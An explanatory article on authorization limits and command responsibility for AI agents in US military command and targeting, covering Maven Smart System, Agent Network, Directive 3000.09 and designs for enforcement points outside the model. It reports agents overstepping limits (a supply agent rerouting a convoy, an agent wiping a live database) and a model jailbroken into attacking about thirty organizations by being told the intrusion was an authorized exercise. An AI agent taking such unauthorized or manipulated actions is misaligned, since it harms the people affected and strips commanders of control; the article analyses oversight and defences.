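# Authorization limits and command responsibility for AI agents in military command and targeting

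## What AI agents do in military command and targeting

An AI agent is software built around an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by planning, calling other programs and adjusting to the results. Armed forces have begun to connect such agents to the systems commanders use to plan operations and choose targets. This raises the questions of what limits to place on an agent and who answers when it crosses them. The limits, which together form the agent's authorization boundary, cover what it may do, against what, where, when and on whose authority. Two existing concepts address who answers, and both developed when every member of a unit was a person. Lawyers use the term command responsibility for a fairly narrow doctrine that makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their effective control. Soldiers work with a broader principle,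 command accountability, by which commanders answer to their superiors for everything their unit does or fails to do.

Most public material on the subject comes from the United States, Britain or NATO. Much of it consists of announcements, proposals and simulations, and classified programs may look different.

### Command, control and the effects chain

Command and control, or C2, is the authority that a designated commander exercises over assigned forces to accomplish a mission, together with the people, equipment, communications and procedures this takes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) defines command as setting the intent and the initial conditions, and control as changing the conditions as events unfold. An admiral exercises command by ordering a task group to keep a strait open for a week and assigning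 six ships to the job. A staff officer exercises control by shifting two of those ships because a submarine has turned up. These definitions leave open who or what performs each function, so they can be used to describe a task passing from an officer to a program without first settling whether doctrine allows it.

Military theorists usually draw command and control (C2) as a cycle. The best known is John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which he used to argue that the side that cycles faster gains an advantage. NATO's C2-Cycle divides the work into collecting, decision-making and effecting, with a connecting function in the middle. Richard and colleagues point out that both diagrams show a single decision-maker going through the cycle, and don't show where one person's authority ends and another's begins.

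An effects chain is the sequence from detecting something to acting on it and assessing the result. Soldiers call it a kill chain when the effect is lethal. The best-documented example is the workflow in Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the workflow in detail, drawing on public demonstrations, a recent book and unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds the platform.

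The process starts by combining drone video, satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals in one map display. In 2024, the installation at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. A user then picks one of the detected targets, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, chooses one and orders the strike. Afterwards, the user watches the sensor feeds to see what the strike did, and what they show may start the process again.

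In this sequence, software detects and ranks, while people validate, choose and give the orders. The sequence doesn't require an AI agent, because each program performs a fixed function when a person or another program calls it. An agent can also work out which function to call next.

### How an agent works

Richard and colleagues describe a generic agent for command posts and warn that fielded systems may differ. Suppose a planning officer wants options for keeping a port supplied for ten days. The officer types this goal into the operator interface, which people use to direct the agent, see its results and override it. The interface sends the goal to the orchestrator, a control program that runs everything else. The orchestrator then passes the goal to the model, typically a large language model, along with a list of available tools: databases, sensors, mapping services and connections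 to other command systems.

The model produces text that specifies the next step, such as a query to the fuel database. The orchestrator runs the query, writes the result into memory, and sends the goal and the accumulated results back to the model, which produces the next step. This repeats until the model produces an answer or the run reaches a limit on steps or time. If the job is large, the orchestrator starts subagents, which are further instances with narrower assignments, and merges their results. The full record of steps, tool calls and intermediate results is the agent's trajectory.

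In this arrangement the model can only write text, and connected tools carry out what it writes. The tools therefore determine what an agent can do. The same model could act as a research assistant if connected to a search index, or assign aircraft to missions if connected to the system that makes those assignments.

An AI agent combines a drone's ability to act with a chatbot's open range of output. A drone that follows waypoints acts in the physical world with nobody at the controls, but an operator has fixed its route in advance, and a tester can fly that route. A chatbot can write about nearly anything, but it stops once it has answered, and a person has to act on the answer. An agent's operator supplies a goal and leaves the software to choose the steps. The line between agents and these other systems is not sharp, and Richard and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree.

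One paper draws on recurring definitions in the technical literature to identify seven properties that make agents useful but also hard to test. The examples here adapt the paper's five invented command and control (C2) scenarios.

| Property | What it means | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | The agent keeps information across sessions and changes of operator. | The night watch in a task group inherits a picture of the sea that the agent built up over earlier watches. |
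| Objective flexibility | The agent reorders its priorities when circumstances change, without an instruction to do so. | Enemy forces move, and a planning agent drops one line of work for another. |
| Expanding integration | The set of platforms, databases and tools can grow after certification. | New units join the force, and the agent starts drawing on their reports and recommending tasks for them. |
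| Open-ended action space | New actions arise from reasoning toward a goal, so designers cannot list them all beforehand. | Given a theater-wide priority, an agent shifts resources between commands that never asked for a change. |
| Proactive information seeking | The agent picks the sources it queries. | To fill a gap in the picture, the agent queries a submarine's acoustic sensors and passes over an airborne radar. |
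| Accumulated non-determinism | Variation at each step feeds into the next, so identical starts can end far apart. | Two staffs enter the same campaign objective and receive different plans. |
| Multi-agent coordination and delegation | An orchestrator hands tasks to subagents, often in ordinary language. | One subagent models strikes, another supply, a third intelligence collection, and the orchestrator merges their summaries. |

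Non-determinism accumulates over the steps of a run. If a model has a hypothetical 2 percent chance of departing from its most common choice at each step, the chance of a 40-step run with no departures is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45 percent. More than half of all runs from the same starting point would therefore leave the usual path at some step, and every later step would build on that departure. A single successful trial is therefore weak evidence of how the next run will go.

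Proactive information seeking may shift authority more than the other capabilities do, although it looks harmless beside them. Richard and colleagues borrow three measures from the command-and-control theorists Alberts and Hayes: who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. An agent that chooses sources determines what information a commander reasons from, so it in effect shares in the decision. Delegation among subagents replaces exchanges that staff officers used to handle, and persistent memory changes what an incoming watch officer knows. These changes can redistribute authority within a headquarters without anyone ordering a reorganization. Richard and colleagues base this reasoning on the literature, and their paper includes no experiment on a fielded agent.

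### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and policymakers use three phrases to describe a person's role in an AI agent's actions. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the action waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the action goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, the action goes ahead and nobody is in a position to intervene.

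US Army Cyber Command runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, told a conference in October 2026 that all work by its agents has a human in the loop for now. He added that his headquarters reviews daily and weekly which tasks the agents may do alone, and widens their autonomy as they prove themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that the command is also seeking an offensive agent that "must operate with minimal human oversight", though whether a working version exists is unknown.

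Terms such as "human in the loop" describe single actions better than whole systems. One agent might search databases without anyone approving the queries, redirect a surveillance drone unless a watch officer objects, and wait for a signature before firing a weapon. Saying that a system has a human in the loop is therefore of little use without specifying which actions need human approval.

### Maven Smart System

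Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense (called the Department of War by the present administration) founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir replaced it and remains a partner. The government owns the platform, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

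Project Maven was first meant to spare analysts the work of fetching data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was its founding director, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that his people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that getting from identifying a target to acting on it once required people to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, credits the platform with letting a 20-person Army team do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003. That comparison comes from exercises and measures staffing and pace, not mistaken targets.

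The platform has spread fast. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. CSIS estimated that it had roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from about 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. US forces relied on it in the 2026 war with Iran. Terrill reports that an agreement of 1 October 2026 allows every Marine Corps command to have accounts, and that the Marines already file their situation reports through a Maven application. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that the platform is now used beyond targeting, including for logistics, supply chains and force readiness.

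Most of Maven is computer vision, data integration and a well-designed screen. Its agents run on a layer of language-model tools supplied by Palantir. One of these tools, Maven Agent Studio, gives users "interactive assistants equipped with enterprise-specific information and tools". In a demonstration that Palantir published in March 2026, one of its agents received drone detections and recommended possible next steps. Until then, the underlying model had been Anthropic's Claude, according to CSIS. Maven is therefore best understood as a platform that can host agents. The Pentagon also has a separate project, Agent Network, which Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes as aimed at embedding agents into command-and-control systems like Maven.

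### Agent Network

Agent Network is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026. The Department of War's press release for the strategy, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, describes the project as covering agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January uses the same phrase and requires a first demonstration by users within six months (Department of War, 2026).

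The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the Agent Network project. By April 2026, CDAO's *Organization* page listed the project as launched with Indo-Pacific Command, with a framework for agents planned first and "initial targeting agents within the first year" to follow. The Department of War announced the project publicly on 25 June in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. In it, officials said the agents would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The regional commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, a newer firm that makes software for orchestrating agents. Lisbeth Perez of MeriTalk reports that the first uses concern military decision-making and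 predictive targeting, and that the Pentagon wants units to draw agents from a common network instead of building their own.

In the June release, the Pentagon also stated that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is probably not a retreat from the January wording about kill chain execution, which CDAO still had on its website in September 2026. That wording ties the kill chain to decision support, which an agent can provide up to the moment of firing without firing anything. The two statements are compatible if agents work at every stage of the chain while a person picks the target and gives the order.

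How much this leaves to the person depends on what counts as selecting. Suppose agents sift 300 candidate targets and present three to the commander, who chooses among them. Possibly no human has looked at the 297 that the software set aside. The denial also does not cover much of what happens between scanning and striking, such as ranking candidates, matching weapons to them, moving sensors and drafting orders. It describes the system at launch, so binding rules for later versions have to come from elsewhere, chiefly from Pentagon directives and doctrine.

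There is little public information about how Agent Network was tested or what its agents may do. In June the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but did not describe the tests or give results. In its announcement, it did not name the models or tools, or say whether the agents may change the contents of operational systems or only read them, or which actions need approval. Some of this information may exist in classified form, since the January memorandum refers to a classified annex on special initiatives.

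### Ability and authorization

The missing details all bear on the difference between what an agent can do, which depends on its tools, and what it is authorized to do, which depends on a commander. For example, a supply agent might need a login to the ammunition database to report stocks, and the same login might also let it change delivery orders. If its goal is to keep the artillery supplied, it could reroute a convoy. Every computer involved would accept the order as valid, even though no one with authority over the convoy had given it.

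Civilian firms have already had accidents of this kind. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, technology founder Illia Pashkov cites a company whose agent wiped a live production database. The agent evidently had the access to do so.

What an agent can do easily differs from what it is authorized to do, because system access and military authorization take different forms. A login usually just grants or denies access to a system, but a military authorization limits the type of target, the area and the time, and requires a particular officer's approval and compliance with the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and against whom force may be used. Commanders also tend to give goals without specifying the steps, which Richard and colleagues note often leaves authorization boundaries ambiguous. Each new tool or data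 feed then lets the agent do more without changing the commander's order.

The number of agents also makes them harder to oversee. A Pentagon intelligence-security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that many offices are starting to deploy agents, and spoke favorably of letting people build their own. But the official also said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

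## The view that existing rules and command accountability are enough

The Pentagon holds that the armed forces already know how to manage the gap between what an agent can do and what it is authorized to do. In its view, law and orders bind the people who use a weapon, commanders answer for the results, and an agent is just another tool. No official has set out the whole position in one place, so it has to be pieced together from a directive on autonomous weapons, a targeting manual, a presidential memorandum and statements to the press.

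### The case for the present rules

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, places its duties on people, because a program can't obey or break the law of war and can't be court-martialed. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. If a database wrongly lists a school as a barracks and an agent recommends striking it, the officer who gives the order owes the same care as an officer working from a faulty paper map.

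Defenders of the present rules can argue that commanders have for decades answered for weapons they do not fully understand. They can cite this as a similar case when critics ask how a commander can answer for a model whose workings nobody can fully explain. The captain of a warship has not read the code that guides her missiles, and would probably learn little from it. She relies on the engineers who tested the missiles, a crew trained to fire them, and instructions on the conditions in which they work, but she still answers for what they hit. The directive makes this practice a rule. It requires the heads of the combatant commands to use autonomous weapons in keeping with their design, testing, certification and operator training, and requires the services to make sure that commanders understand what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do.

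The remaining argument is that limits should take the form of orders because a commander can revise orders during the fight. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Engineers might build an agent that cannot propose targets more than 20 kilometers inland, and the enemy might then move its launchers to 25. A commander can change an order in a minute, but if only a contractor can change the software, the launchers may fire before the limit is changed. An enemy who discovers the limit will also keep its launchers beyond it.

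This argument works against limits that a commander cannot change, but it is much weaker against software limits that she can reset herself, so it doesn't rule out all technical enforcement. It also explains why the Pentagon resists treating caution as if it had no drawbacks. The directive's glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. Under that definition, minimizing failures does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target.

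### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the directive in November 2012. The directive regulates how the Pentagon develops, tests, approves and uses weapons with autonomous functions. When the Pentagon reissued it in 2023, Breaking Defense reported that it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

The rules depend on whether a weapon system is autonomous or semi-autonomous. An autonomous system, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. It is still autonomous if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, so a missile that picks one tank out of a formation an operator has chosen can be semi-autonomous.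 All tanks of a certain model are not a specific group, so a missile that searches a valley for any tank of that model is autonomous.

Designers of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a human in the loop. A commander might exercise her judgment once, by activating an autonomous weapon over a stretch of sea where only enemy warships are sailing, and let the weapon choose among them. The glossary does not define "appropriate", but the directive attaches some engineering requirements to the phrase. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or request more input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and let them switch functions on and off.

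Most autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval from senior officials. The first comes before formal development, from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

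Before a weapon is fielded, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief as one of the three reviewers, and the checks become more demanding. The three officials verify that training, doctrine and controls have been shown to work in practice, that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's data and surroundings, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. If its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially, the weapon has to go through both approvals again.

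Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though they still go through ordinary procurement and are subject to the directive's other requirements.

| Exempt weapon | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use | A missile homes in on a tank that an operator has picked. |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against objects in a time-critical or saturation attack | A ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. |
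| Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects | A gun protects a robot boat from attack drones. |
| Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | A jammer finds and cuts a drone's radio link. |

In an urgent military need, the officials who run the review can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it.

The exemptions for defensive weapons are based on the speed argument. When a salvo of missiles approaches, a crew has no time to approve each shot, so the Pentagon lets the machine fire and keeps a person there to stop it. The exemptions cover only supervised defense against objects, so they are not a precedent for an agent that searches for people or headquarters to attack.

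### Why an agent that recommends targets may fall outside the directive

The directive applies only to weapon systems. An agent that queries databases and shows a commander three candidate targets does not fire a weapon, so the Pentagon could treat it as ordinary software. The directive also excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so an agent built to attack enemy networks, like the one Army Cyber Command is seeking, would fall outside the directive even if nobody supervised it.

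Officials could instead count the agent as part of the weapon that carries out its recommendations. The directive's rules on testing, training and legal review would then apply, but its senior review probably would not. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, and their definition expressly allows software to cue potential targets to operators and to prioritize selected ones, provided that the operator keeps control over selection.

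The weak point in that reasoning is the definition of "selection". The glossary defines it as the identification of a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. When an agent filters the candidates and an officer chooses from what remains, "identification" could refer to the filtering or to the final choice. If it refers to the filtering, the officer has not fully selected the target, so the weapon is not clearly semi-autonomous. It is not autonomous either, because it engages nothing until the officer acts.

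The definitions also depend on intention. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, so two identical machines could fall into different categories if their users plan to operate them differently. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, and sees the lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is as a critical gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would clearly bring recommending agents under the rules. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's own National Defense University, calls the directive good and necessary, but insufficient in scope and depth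 given the progress of AI.

When an agent falls outside the directive, the officer who approves its recommendation must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and her commander is still accountable for the strike. But the agent is not subject to the one procedure that requires three senior officials to examine a system before anyone uses it.

International commitments are broader but less binding. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which has no legal force but has been endorsed by dozens of other states. It calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses of military AI, for training that helps personnel understand a system's limits, and for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration covers decision-support software as well as weapons,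 so it applies to an agent that only recommends targets.

Allied governments use similarly flexible language. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" together with clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education. In a joint statement of September 2025, 42 states favored the stricter-sounding "meaningful human control". Britain's defense ministry also uses that phrase in wider guidance, where it ties control to whatever human involvement suits the context. The wording may therefore matter less than how each armed force applies it.

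### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how the U.S. military services decide together what to strike. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News saw the document, which is unclassified but not public, and described it in a June article that NDTV carried. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It also says that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". These passages are a forecast and don't authorize any unit to field such a system, but doctrine shapes what officers train for and what the services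 ask industry to build.

The same document also warns the forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, noting that algorithms can take in intelligence far faster than people can. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting says that automation cannot replace human thinking. Whatever tool a headquarters uses, "commanders are responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, and for following the law of war and the rules of engagement.

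The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm. It came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to a multi-year process, and it is unclear whether they reflect the war with Iran.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That could be true of present systems, and the doctrine could still be right about where targeting is heading. But the Pentagon can decide which decisions are "critical", and an agent makes many smaller ones before it recommends anything. Commanders remain as responsible under the doctrine as they were before, even though it predicts that they will make fewer of the decisions they answer for.

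### The presidential memorandum and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject. Under its accountability clause, commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" at every level of command for meeting obligations that concern Americans' rights. The clause prohibits using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and requires respect for civil liberties and privacy. It doesn't mention mistaken strikes abroad.

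The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads the clause more broadly, and concludes that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. Other passages in the memorandum support this reading. They require AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and define the chain of command as a succession of individuals. An agent has no place in that succession, so it could pass an order along but could never be the authority for it. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), however, dismisses the memorandum's assurances on constitutional rights as lip service.

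For agents in the effects chain, the more consequential provision may be the one that gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires him to review it every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". This wording could easily cover an agent that redirects another commander's forces without firing a shot. The memorandum also requires, within 120 days, standardized methods for testing national security AI, which would support whatever the new directive requires.

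No updated directive was publicly known by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a text without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Either way, outsiders can't tell whether the definitions now cover agents that make recommendations or whether the exemptions have changed. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building a new Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots across the services. A 30 November memorandum sets 1 October 2027 for the start of its initial operations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

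### Whether review, training and orders secure human judgment

The main objection to the Pentagon's position is that it requires human judgment but provides no mechanism to ensure it. Suppose two headquarters use the same agent. In one, an officer receives three recommendations an hour, opens the imagery for each and rejects a third of them. In the other, an officer receives 80 an hour, has 45 seconds for each and approves nearly all. Both arrangements allow human judgment in the sense that the officer could say no, and the directive gives a reviewer no threshold for deciding that the second has failed.

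Defenders reply that no threshold could suit both a missile salvo and a planned strike on a building in a city. The drafters therefore left the level to people who know the weapon and the mission, and relied on the surrounding institutions to enforce it. Reviewers check whether the controls and workload allow operators to make real decisions. Trainers teach operators where the system fails, and the services must certify that operators have had this training. Rules of engagement can then require, for example, that a general approve any strike near a school. An officer who ignores such a rule has disobeyed an order, and her superiors can relieve or punish her. These rules do constrain officers, and a commander can tighten them overnight without changing the software.

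How well the existing system works depends on whether its institutions do their job. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's responsible AI program in October 2026. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the program's implementation plan were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten positions, and the coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. These gaps matter for Directive 3000.09 because its senior reviewers must verify that a weapon using AI is consistent with that implementation plan.

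GAO also surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300 under way. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The survey still counts against the claim that the institutions around a new system can already be relied on to supply what the directive leaves open, though it doesn't show that poor oversight led to a bad strike.

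Reviewers are under pressure to work faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and a service may not repeat another service's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. Commanders are to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. The memorandum covers only counter-drone systems and does not change the rules for using them. The reasoning is hard to fault for a soldier facing a drone attack. But a similar approach to targeting agents would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to hold one back, at a time when testers have little experience with how such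 agents fail.

Rules of engagement cover agents more reliably than the reviews do, since they apply whether or not anyone classifies the agent as a weapon. But they work through a person's decision, and the supply agent described earlier could reroute its convoy before any officer knew there was a decision to make. Punishing someone afterwards does not stop the convoy, though it may make the next commander more careful about what she connects an agent to, provided she can find out what the agent is able to do.

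## The view that authority must be enforced outside the model

Some researchers have looked for a firmer control than orders because of cases like the one in which a supply agent reroutes a convoy before any officer hears of it. They want an enforcement point, a component outside the AI model that checks each action the agent proposes and can block it before it takes effect. Burak Oktenli, a researcher in Washington who works on autonomous systems, made the military case for this in a June 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He shares the objection that Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but supplies no mechanism for it.

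Oktenli argues from principle and reports no prototype or trial. Some of the engineering exists, but most of that work comes from civilian research on agents that handle email, web pages and company databases.

### Oktenli's argument

Oktenli worries that supervision can come too late. If an agent acts by default while an officer watches, any action it finishes before she can step in is, in practice, unauthorized. She "owns the consequence but never owned the decision." His remedy is a bounded hold, which amounts to a human in the loop with a deadline. Before a high-stakes action, the system waits for a fixed period and aborts if authorization has not arrived by the end.

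Oktenli also worries that an enemy can persuade a model to drop its safeguards. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that a state-linked group had convinced its model that a real intrusion was an authorized defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of attacking roughly thirty organizations. Safeguards trained into a model have the same weaknesses as the model, because whoever controls its inputs can often change what it treats as permitted. Oktenli would keep those safeguards as a first layer but put the binding check outside the model, preferably in hardware the agent does not control. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for civilian software. Training reduces how often models propose unauthorized actions, but it makes compliance likely rather than certain and leaves no record of decisions for auditors to read.

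The remaining problem is that harmless steps can add up to harm. An agent might move a drone, scan a building and open a network connection, each of which is permitted, and produce a result that nobody would have approved. Oktenli's remaining remedy is to give the agent less autonomy as the stakes rise. The agent may collect sensor data or reposition a drone by itself, but a human must authorize a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. MeriTalk describes reviews at Army Cyber Command that already sort tasks by hand in a similar way.

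Oktenli pairs each remedy with one of the problems, but the last pairing doesn't work. A check that sorts actions by their stakes evaluates each one separately, so it misses harm that builds up through low-stakes steps. Scaling autonomy to the stakes is a good idea for other reasons, but catching accumulated harm requires a check that accounts for what the agent has already done.

### What an authorization would have to contain

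An enforcement point needs a standard to check actions against, and most military orders are written for people. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* suggests that in a high-intensity war with no civilians present, a commander might tell an autonomous system to "identify and destroy targets" in a defined area. An officer could follow that order, but a program would also need the order to specify what counts as a target, when the permission ends and who can withdraw it.

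No armed force appears to have published a machine-readable format for this. The table below combines military limits with fields from civilian designs, chiefly the signed digital token in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026). The example is invented and follows a brigade hunting rocket launchers in a valley.

| Field | What it settles | Example |
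|---|---|---|
| Issuing commander | Whose authority the agent is using | The brigade commander, with her digital signature |
| Agent identity | Which agent may use the grant | One planning agent, in one software version |
| Action and target class | What it may do, and to what | Re-task sensors, move munitions and request strikes, against rocket launchers only |
| Area | Where it may act | The valley, except a 500-meter circle around a clinic |
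| Time window | When its actions may take effect | 0400 to 1000 |
| Effect ceiling | The most damage it may cause | One munition per launcher and two strikes in all |
| Expiry | When the grant lapses unless someone renews it | 30 minutes after the last renewal |
| Revocation | Who can cancel it early, and how | The commander or her fires officer, by a message to every enforcement point |
| Right to delegate | What it may pass to subagents | Sensor tasks only, one level down |

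The time window is set to fit the operation, and the grant's shorter expiry is a precaution. If the commander is killed or loses her link at 0500, the grant lapses automatically within half an hour, even though the window runs until 1000.

*ARC* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism for civilian robotics, a record that binds one robot to one class of task at one site and names a responsible person. The name matters for accountability, but someone has to assign that responsibility. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states that technical architecture "cannot manufacture accountability that the organization has not assigned."

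This kind of record also addresses much of the Pentagon's concern about rigid limits, because a commander can sign a new area field herself when the enemy moves.

Writing the record is harder. *The Agent Operating System* calls translating stated authority into concrete permissions the hardest security problem it addresses, and does not claim a general solution. If the permissions are too broad, the agent can do things its commander never meant, and if they are too narrow, it can't do its job. For example, an order to keep the artillery supplied doesn't name any databases, and somebody has to decide whether it covers changing another unit's deliveries. David Petraeus, the retired US general, and his co-author argue that commanders will have to do this work before the battle. According to Hvylya's *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype*, they want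 the algorithms to include area limits, time limits, target criteria, abort conditions and instructions for when communications fail.

Standards that would let different suppliers' systems read the same record are at an early stage. The US standards agency NIST opened the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST asked the public how to identify, authorize and audit agents, and how to ensure that nobody can later deny having approved an action. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew over 600 formal responses and a demonstration project is planned. The work is aimed at businesses, so a military format would need additional fields, such as target class and effect ceiling.

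### How an enforcement point decides

The enforcement point sits between the agent's model and its tools. In *ActGov* (2026), a program intercepts the proposed tool call and records its context. The program checks the call first against the minimum permissions the task requires, then against security rules. The call runs only if it passes both checks.

The program does not rely on a language model for the security verdict, so text planted in an email is much less likely to change the verdict. It also considers where a value came from. A parameter may be harmless when the user typed it and malicious when the agent took it from an untrusted email. Similarly, coordinates in a commander's order would deserve more trust than those in an intercepted radio message.

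An authorization system can have outcomes besides approval and refusal. *Agentao* (2026) has three: allow, ask a person, or deny. Its algorithm first rejects any action on a list of absolute prohibitions, then rejects any action that changes data if the session is read-only, and then applies more specific rules. Oktenli has four outcomes: act, hand to a human, hold, or abort. The hold is the addition for military use, because a target may be gone before an ordinary approval queue reaches the request.

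Some newer designs have the memory that Oktenli's argument requires. *ToolGuardian* (2026) can block an agent that reads sensitive local data and then makes an unauthorized network connection, even if its rules permit each capability separately. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) keeps a running label for the sensitivity of everything an agent has accessed during a session. The label can only rise, and once it includes a ban on sending data outside, the system blocks outbound tools. In a coalition headquarters, this could stop an agent that has read an American-only intelligence report from drafting a message to an ally's system an hour later.

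These checks cover only the operations that the enforcement point can detect. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that checks inside an agent's own framework may miss operations that take another route, such as a browser's web requests. Monitors placed lower down catch more of the traffic, but then somebody has to match the commander's restrictions to raw requests. A request such as "Update record 4471" could change a count of spare tires or assign an aircraft a new mission.

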